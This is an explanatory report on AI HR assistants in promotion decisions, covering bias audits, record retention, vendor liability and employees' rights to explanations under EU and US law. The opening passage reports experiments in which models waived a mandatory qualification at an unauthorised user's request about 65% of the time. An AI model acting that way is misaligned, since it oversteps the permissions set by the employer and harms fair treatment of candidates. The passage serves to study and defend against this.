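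The software also has to control who can grant an exception. In one of Roy and colleagues' experiments, a user without the authority asked the models to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied about 65% of the time. Explicit limits on what users could change cut this to 6%, and marking the user's text to distinguish it from the system's instructions cut it further, to about 1%. Even 1% would be too high for promotions if nobody noticed, so Roy and colleagues leave verifying users and enforcing their permissions to the surrounding application.

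An authorised exception can still be a bad one. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a system can check permissions correctly and still carry out an administrator's request that reflects an unfair policy. Storing exceptions separately lets the company count them, and if nine out of ten go to men, it has reason to investigate. The company can also check how the exceptions turned out. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that found an association between managers' exceptions to test-based hiring recommendations and shorter employee tenure.

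### Auditing results instead of reasons

An employer can also check a tool without using explanations, by comparing how often different groups get a favourable result. New York City's Local Law 144 requires this kind of test for certain automated tools used in hiring or promotion. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit in the past year, information about that audit is public, and the employer has notified employees or candidates.

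The audit reports each group's impact ratio, the measure that the FairAware dashboard also showed. Suppose the assistant gave advice on 200 possible promotions:

| Group | Considered | Recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Women who took no parental leave | 70 | 28 | 40% |
| Women who took parental leave | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| **All women** | **80** | **28** | **35%** |

The ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875, which looks acceptable because it is above the 0.8 warning line. But the assistant turned down all ten women who had taken leave. If each had had the same 40% chance as everyone else, all ten would be turned down about 0.6% of the time. The audit misses this because the group is small and because Local Law 144 audits cover only race and gender, as *Null Compliance* (2024) notes.

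A low ratio has the opposite limitation. If the assistant had recommended 20 of the 80 women, the ratio would be 0.625, and women would have received 12 fewer recommendations than at the men's rate. Nobody could tell from the ratio whether Dana was one of the 12, or whether the women differed from the men in some relevant qualification.

Changing one fact in Dana's file tests the decision in her own case, but it can miss an unfair rule. Suppose the company requires five years of continuous full-time service, which 60% of its men and 30% of its women have. Changing the recorded sex in any file wouldn't change the answer, because the rule is the same for everyone. But if the assistant recommended exactly those who met the rule, it would recommend women at half the rate of men, an impact ratio of 0.5. An employer therefore needs to test changes to individual files and also calculate the impact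 ratio.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to connect them. The method takes each person's protected traits and their proxies, sets them to the values of the favoured group, and runs the scoring model again. The shift is the original score minus the new one:

$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0})$$

Here $P$ is the set of protected traits and proxies, and the arrow stands for changing them to the favoured group's values. If Dana scores 58 with her real file and 66 with the altered one, her shift is −8. With a pass mark of 60, the change turns her fail into a pass, so the software flags her case. A colleague who goes from 40 to 48 has the same shift but fails either way.

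Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of cases the method ranked highest uncovered 55% of the people who had been denied a favourable result because of their traits, compared with 6% when reviewers picked cases by group. That would be very useful to an HR department with time for only a few checks. But the test used census data on incomes, so it doesn't cover applicants or employees. It is also partly circular, because Barach defines an unfair result as one that reverses when the software changes these same traits. The figures can't measure bias from unlisted proxies. Correcting the flagged cases improved the impact ratio but didn't bring it up to the legal standard. Barach attributes the remaining gap to qualifications that also carry information about protected traits.

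### How well Local Law 144 has worked

The law has produced few audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the public audits they could find as of early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The other 98% did not necessarily break the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the final version covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decision-making, and that employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose managers make the final call on promotions could easily decide that its HR assistant falls outside the law. The article also reports that many employers lack data on applicants' race and gender, which is needed to calculate an impact ratio. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary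 Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers that stopped using the tools altogether. The number of audits therefore doesn't show how many employers simply ignored the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance site RiskTemplate. These breaches were not proven, but the size of the gap suggests that the city's checks were missing a lot.

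*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCWP has also gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner, so the law's early record may be a poor guide to the risk an employer faces now. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but each would still cover only race and gender.

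### How long employers must keep the data

California's civil rights rules on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*. They require employers to keep personnel records for four years, including the data that goes into such a system and the results it produces. If the rules applied to Dana's employer, it would have to keep the data behind the March 2026 advice until March 2030.

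The European Union's AI Act divides record-keeping duties between the company that builds a system and the employer that uses it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, which include those intended for promotion decisions, to be able to record events automatically. Article 26(6) requires employers to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties for employment systems until 2 December 2027.

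Six months of logs may be too short a record for a promotion dispute. An employer that deleted its logs after the minimum period would lose the 12 March logs in mid-September, before the October question about Dana. Article 12 also doesn't list the reviewer's reasons among the things an HR system must log, so an employer could comply and still be unable to explain why the manager agreed with the assistant.

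### Whether the vendor or the employer answers for the result

A US employer remains responsible when it uses a vendor's tool. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that federal discrimination law covers an employer's decisions whether a person or an automated system makes them, and protects current employees as well as applicants. It is unsettled whether the vendor can be liable too.

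*Mobley v. Workday*, which job applicants filed in California in 2023, is the leading case on this. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. Workday argued that it wasn't their employer. In 2024 the court let the case continue because Workday could be the employers' "agent", since the employers had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that this ruling relied heavily on how much decision-making authority the software had. In June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California law, including claims by people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Both rulings accept only that the allegations could support a claim, and no court has yet found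 that the software discriminated or that Workday is liable.

The parties are now disputing whether the applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a joint age-discrimination claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for class status on their wider claims, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

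Workday's defence against a hiring class action shows how much can depend on records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. A log of which feature ran on which application could settle whether the AI features scored each applicant, and the applicants' ages would allow at least a basic comparison of rates by age.

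Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates for older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

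The agency theory may be harder to apply to an HR assistant that advises a manager than to software that rejects people automatically, because the assistant is further from making the decision. But if decision records showed that managers accepted 98% of the assistant's promotion advice within ten seconds, a plaintiff could argue that the company had delegated the decision in practice. Records that showed managers opening files and overruling the advice would support the vendor's account, and the employer would then have to defend its managers' reasons.

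### What detailed logs cost employees

Each decision record copies documents from an employee's personnel file. If 200 managers each ask five questions a week about named employees, and each record stores four documents, the company adds 200,000 copies in a 50-week year. Under California's four-year retention rule, it could hold 800,000 at a time. A thief or curious administrator who got into that archive would find employees' reviews, absences and pay in one place, sorted by the questions managers had asked about them.

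The archive can also keep information that was supposed to be deleted. If company policy removes a disciplinary warning after a year, a decision record made a month before the removal still contains it. Managers lose some privacy too, because the log shows which pages they opened and for how long.

An employer could store a version number for each document instead of a copy, provided the HR system keeps old versions. A digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from a document, takes up even less space and reveals almost nothing. The employer can use it to check whether Dana's review has changed since March, but not to recover the March version.

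A better way to limit record-keeping is to vary the detail with the stakes. For a company-wide turnover figure, it is usually enough to record the query, date, permissions and result, without names. Advice on a promotion, pay or dismissal justifies a full record, because the employee may need it to show that something went wrong. The company can restrict access to these records, log each time someone opens one, and delete them once the legal retention period and any dispute have ended. California privacy law has applied fully to employees' personal information since January 2023, as the National Law Review notes, so employers there can't treat these logs as mere technical data.

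Bias audits require some of the most sensitive employee data. An auditor can't calculate an impact ratio by race, for example, without knowing people's race. A manager who asks an AI assistant about an employee doesn't need that information, and neither does the assistant. The employer can keep it in a separate file and let only the auditor match it to the decisions.

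## What employees can be told and can challenge

The decision record stays with the employer, so it helps Dana only if somebody tells her what is in it. In March 2026 the company promoted Omar and Lena and turned Dana down. It could explain this in either of two invented letters. The first reads:

"Your profile did not meet the threshold for promotion."

The second reads:

"Your manager, Tom Reed, decided on 12 March not to promote you. He had advice from our HR assistant, which used your 2024 and 2025 reviews, your training record and your total of 130 days' absence. Promotion requires the leadership course, and your training record has no certificate for it. Mr Reed also wrote that your sales results need another good year. If any of this is wrong, you can send the correct document to the HR director by 30 April, and she can reopen the decision."

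| What might be wrong | After the first letter | After the second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Dana took the course, but nobody recorded it | She doesn't know that the course mattered | She sends the certificate |
| All 130 days of absence were parental leave | She doesn't know that anyone looked | She says so and asks whether the days counted |
| One review belongs to another Dana | She doesn't know which reviews the assistant used | She asks for copies and checks |
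| The sales figures are out of date | She doesn't know that sales mattered | She sends the current figures |
| HR waived the course for Lena | She can't tell | She still can't tell |
| The assistant marks down people who took leave | She can't tell | She has grounds for suspicion but no proof |

Dana can say that she disagrees with the first letter, but she can't give grounds for disputing it because she doesn't know what the threshold was or which facts fell short of it.

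An employee can challenge an explanation if each reason in it could be proved wrong by a document, and that document would reach somebody who can change the decision. The second letter meets this test for both the certificate and the sales figures. It would fail if HR accepted Dana's certificate and then gave a new reason for refusing her. An employer can prevent this by giving all its reasons at once and keeping to the ones in the dated record.

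### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when people consent, but they can then ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

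The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what that information must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

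An expert for the Austrian court thought CK needed her data, the formula, the value given to each factor, and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could check the company's answer. The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

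On a plain reading, "actually applied" requires a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. If the assistant's advice depended on Dana's parental leave, a letter quoting its remark about "limited leadership experience" would not meet that standard. An employer could also cherry-pick among counterfactuals of the kind the Court suggested.

Dana's difficulty is that her manager made the decision, so it was not solely automated. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on that score. Dana could argue that her manager relied on the assistant that heavily. He would reply that he had opened her 2025 review and given a reason of his own.

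Even if she loses that argument, she keeps the ordinary rights to see her personal data and have errors corrected. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, those rights also cover a profile a company has generated about someone. Dana could therefore get her training record, her absence total and very probably the assistant's written advice, but not an account of how the assistant reached that advice.

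### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them working in the United Kingdom, tested the meaning of "solely automated" in the Dutch courts. A drivers' union and the data-rights group Worker Info Exchange supported them. As platform workers, they had no conventional personnel file, but the GDPR protects them as it protects employees.

Some drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud without giving them enough detail to rebut the charge. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this. Other drivers wanted to know how Uber assigned trips and set fares, or how Ola calculated each driver's fraud probability score and earnings profile.

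On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour. It found that human involvement in the disputed account closures was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that its reviewers had any real influence on the outcome. It ordered the companies to disclose the main factors in their automated decisions and how these counted, in enough detail for drivers to check the results. The court held that trade secrets did not justify withholding the explanation altogether.

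These orders entitled the drivers to information, which they would then have to use to clear their names. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in accumulated penalties.

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives such drivers much of this without a lawsuit. Member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. A human has to make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The platform has two weeks to answer a request for review. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

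The Directive's right to an explanation also covers decisions that software only supported, so a platform can't refuse to give one on the grounds that a human reviewed the decision. The Directive does not cover Dana, because her employer is not a digital labour platform.

### The AI Act and the date of Article 86

The AI Act comes closest to giving ordinary employees the same right. Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Article 26(11) requires employers to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

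Article 86 goes further by letting a person demand a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have been based on the system's output, affected her significantly and, in her view, harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She has this right even if a human made the final choice, but it doesn't entitle her to a correction or a second review.

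Like the logging duties, these two duties in Article 26 now apply to employment systems only from 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems, while the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it kept that date.

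Employees may still be unable to use Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Article 6(2), the rule that makes those systems high-risk, has been postponed. An employer could argue that no HR system will count as high-risk until December 2027. An employee could answer that Annex III already lists promotion tools, and that lawmakers could have said so if they wanted to delay Article 86.

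The employer probably has the better argument for most existing tools. Under a transitional rule, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use at a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists this cut-off as moving to the new deadline too. No court seems to have settled the point.

An assistant that only retrieves facts is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers systems intended for decisions on promotion, dismissal or other terms of work, for allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or for monitoring and evaluating performance. A tool for looking up the turnover rate has none of these purposes. Even a listed tool can be exempt under Article 6(3) if it does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk.

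That exemption never covers profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as reliability or performance at work. Predicting Dana's resignation is profiling, and ranking her team by reliability from their absences almost certainly is too, but looking up whether she took a course is not. If a vendor advertises its assistant for promotion advice, the rules also still apply even if most managers use it to look up holiday balances. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the final ones are due by August 2027.

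### State rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an employment decision. Several states have introduced narrower rules:

| Rule | Date in force | What employees get |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | 1 October 2025 | Protection from discrimination by automated systems |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | 1 January 2026 | The same protection, and notice that the employer uses AI |
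| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | An explanation, and an opt-out or appeal, if software replaces human judgment |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | An account of the software's role, correction of facts and human review |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Human review, notice and a description of the data, for discipline and dismissal only |

The Illinois law covers promotion, discipline and dismissal, among other decisions. It bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postal codes as a proxy for protected traits. Dana learns from the notice that her employer uses AI, but this law gives her no right to know why she was turned down.

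California's privacy regulations give employees more, but only when a business uses software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The regulations also do not cover businesses below certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue.

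These rules would probably apply if Dana's manager had accepted the system's advice in ten seconds. Dana could then ask how the system processed her information, what it produced and how her employer used the result. She would have none of these rights if he had reviewed her case properly, even though a careful manager can also act on an incorrect record.

Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies even when a human is involved in the decision. It covers technology that makes, guides or assists a decision, if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. After an adverse outcome, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The employee can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the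 software's output.

The employer doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Dana could have a missing certificate added to the record, but couldn't require a change to the assessment "limited leadership experience". Correcting a fact can still change a score. In the points table for resignation risk, correcting a wrong promotion date would take Dana from 60 points to 45, below the high-risk threshold.

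The Colorado law also exempts tools that only summarise or present information for human review, provided they don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The assistant's answer about turnover would therefore be exempt, but the law could cover its "not yet" on Dana's promotion.

Colorado's AI Act may not cover promotions. National Law Review's *Multistage Notices Under Colorado’s Revamped AI Act* (2026) includes them, but the statute refers to an opportunity that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", and an employer could argue that Dana already has one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so employees can't sue under it themselves.

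California's newest law, signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system when deciding to discipline or dismiss an employee (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used.

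National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example similar to Dana's case. If software flags an employee for chronic absence and the human reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's finding to discipline or dismiss anyone. The law would help Dana if the company tried to fire her over her 130 days, but it wouldn't help with her promotion. A broader bill would have covered promotions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), but the governor vetoed it in 2025.

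Lawmakers also narrowed SB 947 before passing it. An earlier version entitled workers to a copy of the data from the past 12 months and let them sue. The final law entitles them only to a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. An employee looking for a mistake needs the actual entries, but a description such as "attendance records for 2025" might meet the law's wording.

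The law doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out. In a case over the human-review rules, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That would be difficult without a decision record.

### The Houston teachers' secret scores

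The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores in teachers' appraisals that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. Those who wanted to dispute a score had no way to check it, because SAS, the private software company that calculated the scores, kept its method secret.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information available to them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, even though he saw far more of the underlying code than any teacher could.

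Proving a mistake would not have been enough to get a teacher's score corrected promptly, because the district would first have had to pay for a new district-wide analysis, which might have changed everyone else's scores.

In May 2017 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed a trial on the claim that the district had denied the teachers a fair procedure. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, even if that made a fair procedure impossible. In that case, he reasoned, the remedy was to abandon the policy.

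The district settled that October. It paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The teachers never received the full scoring method.

The case is of limited use to Dana if she works for a private company, because the claim relied on the constitutional right to due process, which binds public employers. It was also settled, so no court gave a final ruling. Still, the facts show why access to data may not be enough. Dana can check a training record against her certificate, but a teacher could confirm every pupil's test result and still not know whether SAS had calculated her score correctly.

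### Feeling fairly treated and getting an error corrected

Employers often explain decisions in the hope that people will accept them. *When You Reject People, Tell Them Why*, an opinion article in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that results feel arbitrary to candidates who get no reasons. Its claim that "any explanation is better than no explanation" may be true of people's feelings, but being told "your profile did not meet the threshold" does not help someone correct an error.

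Consider 100 employees whom a company refuses promotion, 10 of them because of a wrong record. With invented figures, two kinds of letter might have these results:

| Result | Friendly but vague letter | Plain letter naming the records |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who call the process fair | 80 | 65 |
| Challenges | 4 | 15 |
| Successful challenges | 2 | 8 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 8 | 2 |

A company that looked only at satisfaction or the number of complaints would choose the vague letter. It could not detect the problem from the success rate either, since about half of the challenges succeed in both cases. It would have to audit a sample of refusals to find out how many errors nobody had challenged.

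Macquarie University's *AI bosses are creating a new problem for gig workers* describes the largest recent experiment on explanations for workers. It measured acceptance among more than 1,100 gig workers, who get their work through apps such as Uber Eats and Deliveroo. The experiment compared local explanations, such as exactly how late a delivery was, with counterfactual ones.

Each type of explanation could be useful by itself, but receiving both overwhelmed workers and reduced their trust, apparently because they had to study the details of their performance while also considering a "what if" scenario. The researchers conclude that workers accept a decision more readily when the explanation is easy to understand, and that the amount of information matters less.

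The university's summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large the problem was. It also doesn't report whether anyone contested a decision. Acceptance is a questionable goal, because an explanation that persuades a worker to accept a mistaken penalty harms him. The result still supports keeping the letter to Dana short, with the records and a counterfactual available if she asks.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether explanations lead employees to challenge more decisions or to win more often. The nearest evidence comes from a 2013 US Federal Trade Commission study in which 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with help from the researchers. About a quarter found and disputed errors that might matter, and about four in five of those consumers got some change to their report.

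That study involved neither applicants nor employees, and it had no comparison group that worked without the reports. It shows that people can find mistakes in records about themselves, but not what an explanation adds beyond access to the records, or how many people would look without a researcher's help. Employees may also hesitate to challenge a manager they see every day, which is presumably why SB 947 bans retaliation and requires the notice to mention the ban.

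### Trade secrets, costs and colleagues' privacy

Vendors and employers object that explanations could expose trade secrets. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that raises this objection must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. Colorado gives employers more discretion, letting them withhold a trade secret as long as they tell the employee that they are withholding something.

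The objection is strongest against handing over a complete formula, which the Austrian expert proposed. A competitor could learn a lot from a vendor's formula, but Dana's missing certificate and the second letter reveal nothing about the assistant's design. If the employer uses a score that nobody can check without the formula, as in Houston, an independent expert can examine the formula in confidence, or the employer can stop using the score for serious decisions.

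Businesses also object to the cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses. The state issued interim draft rules on 6 October 2026, and they were not final when the Chamber commented later that month. The Chamber asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and when the duties under them begin. The complaint about timing is reasonable, since the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it has little bearing on whether employees should get explanations.

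California's governor objected more broadly when he vetoed the 2025 bill. He said it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. An employer can address this concern by writing detailed letters only for decisions that justify a full decision record. The record already contains most of the information for each letter, and writing 40 letters at 15 minutes each would take ten hours.

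Colleagues' privacy is a harder problem. To show unequal treatment, Dana would need to know that HR waived the course for Lena. SB 947 requires employers to anonymise other people in any description they provide, but that wouldn't protect Lena. Only three people applied and Dana knows who the other two are, so if the company told her that "one successful applicant received a waiver", she could probably work out which one.

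The company could instead publish its rule on waivers, so that Dana would know she could ask for one. The HR director, who may see both files, could compare them and tell Dana whether the same rule had applied to her. If Dana didn't trust the answer, an authority or a court could read Lena's file and decide how much of it Dana needed to see. The Court of Justice takes this approach to both trade secrets and other people's personal data.
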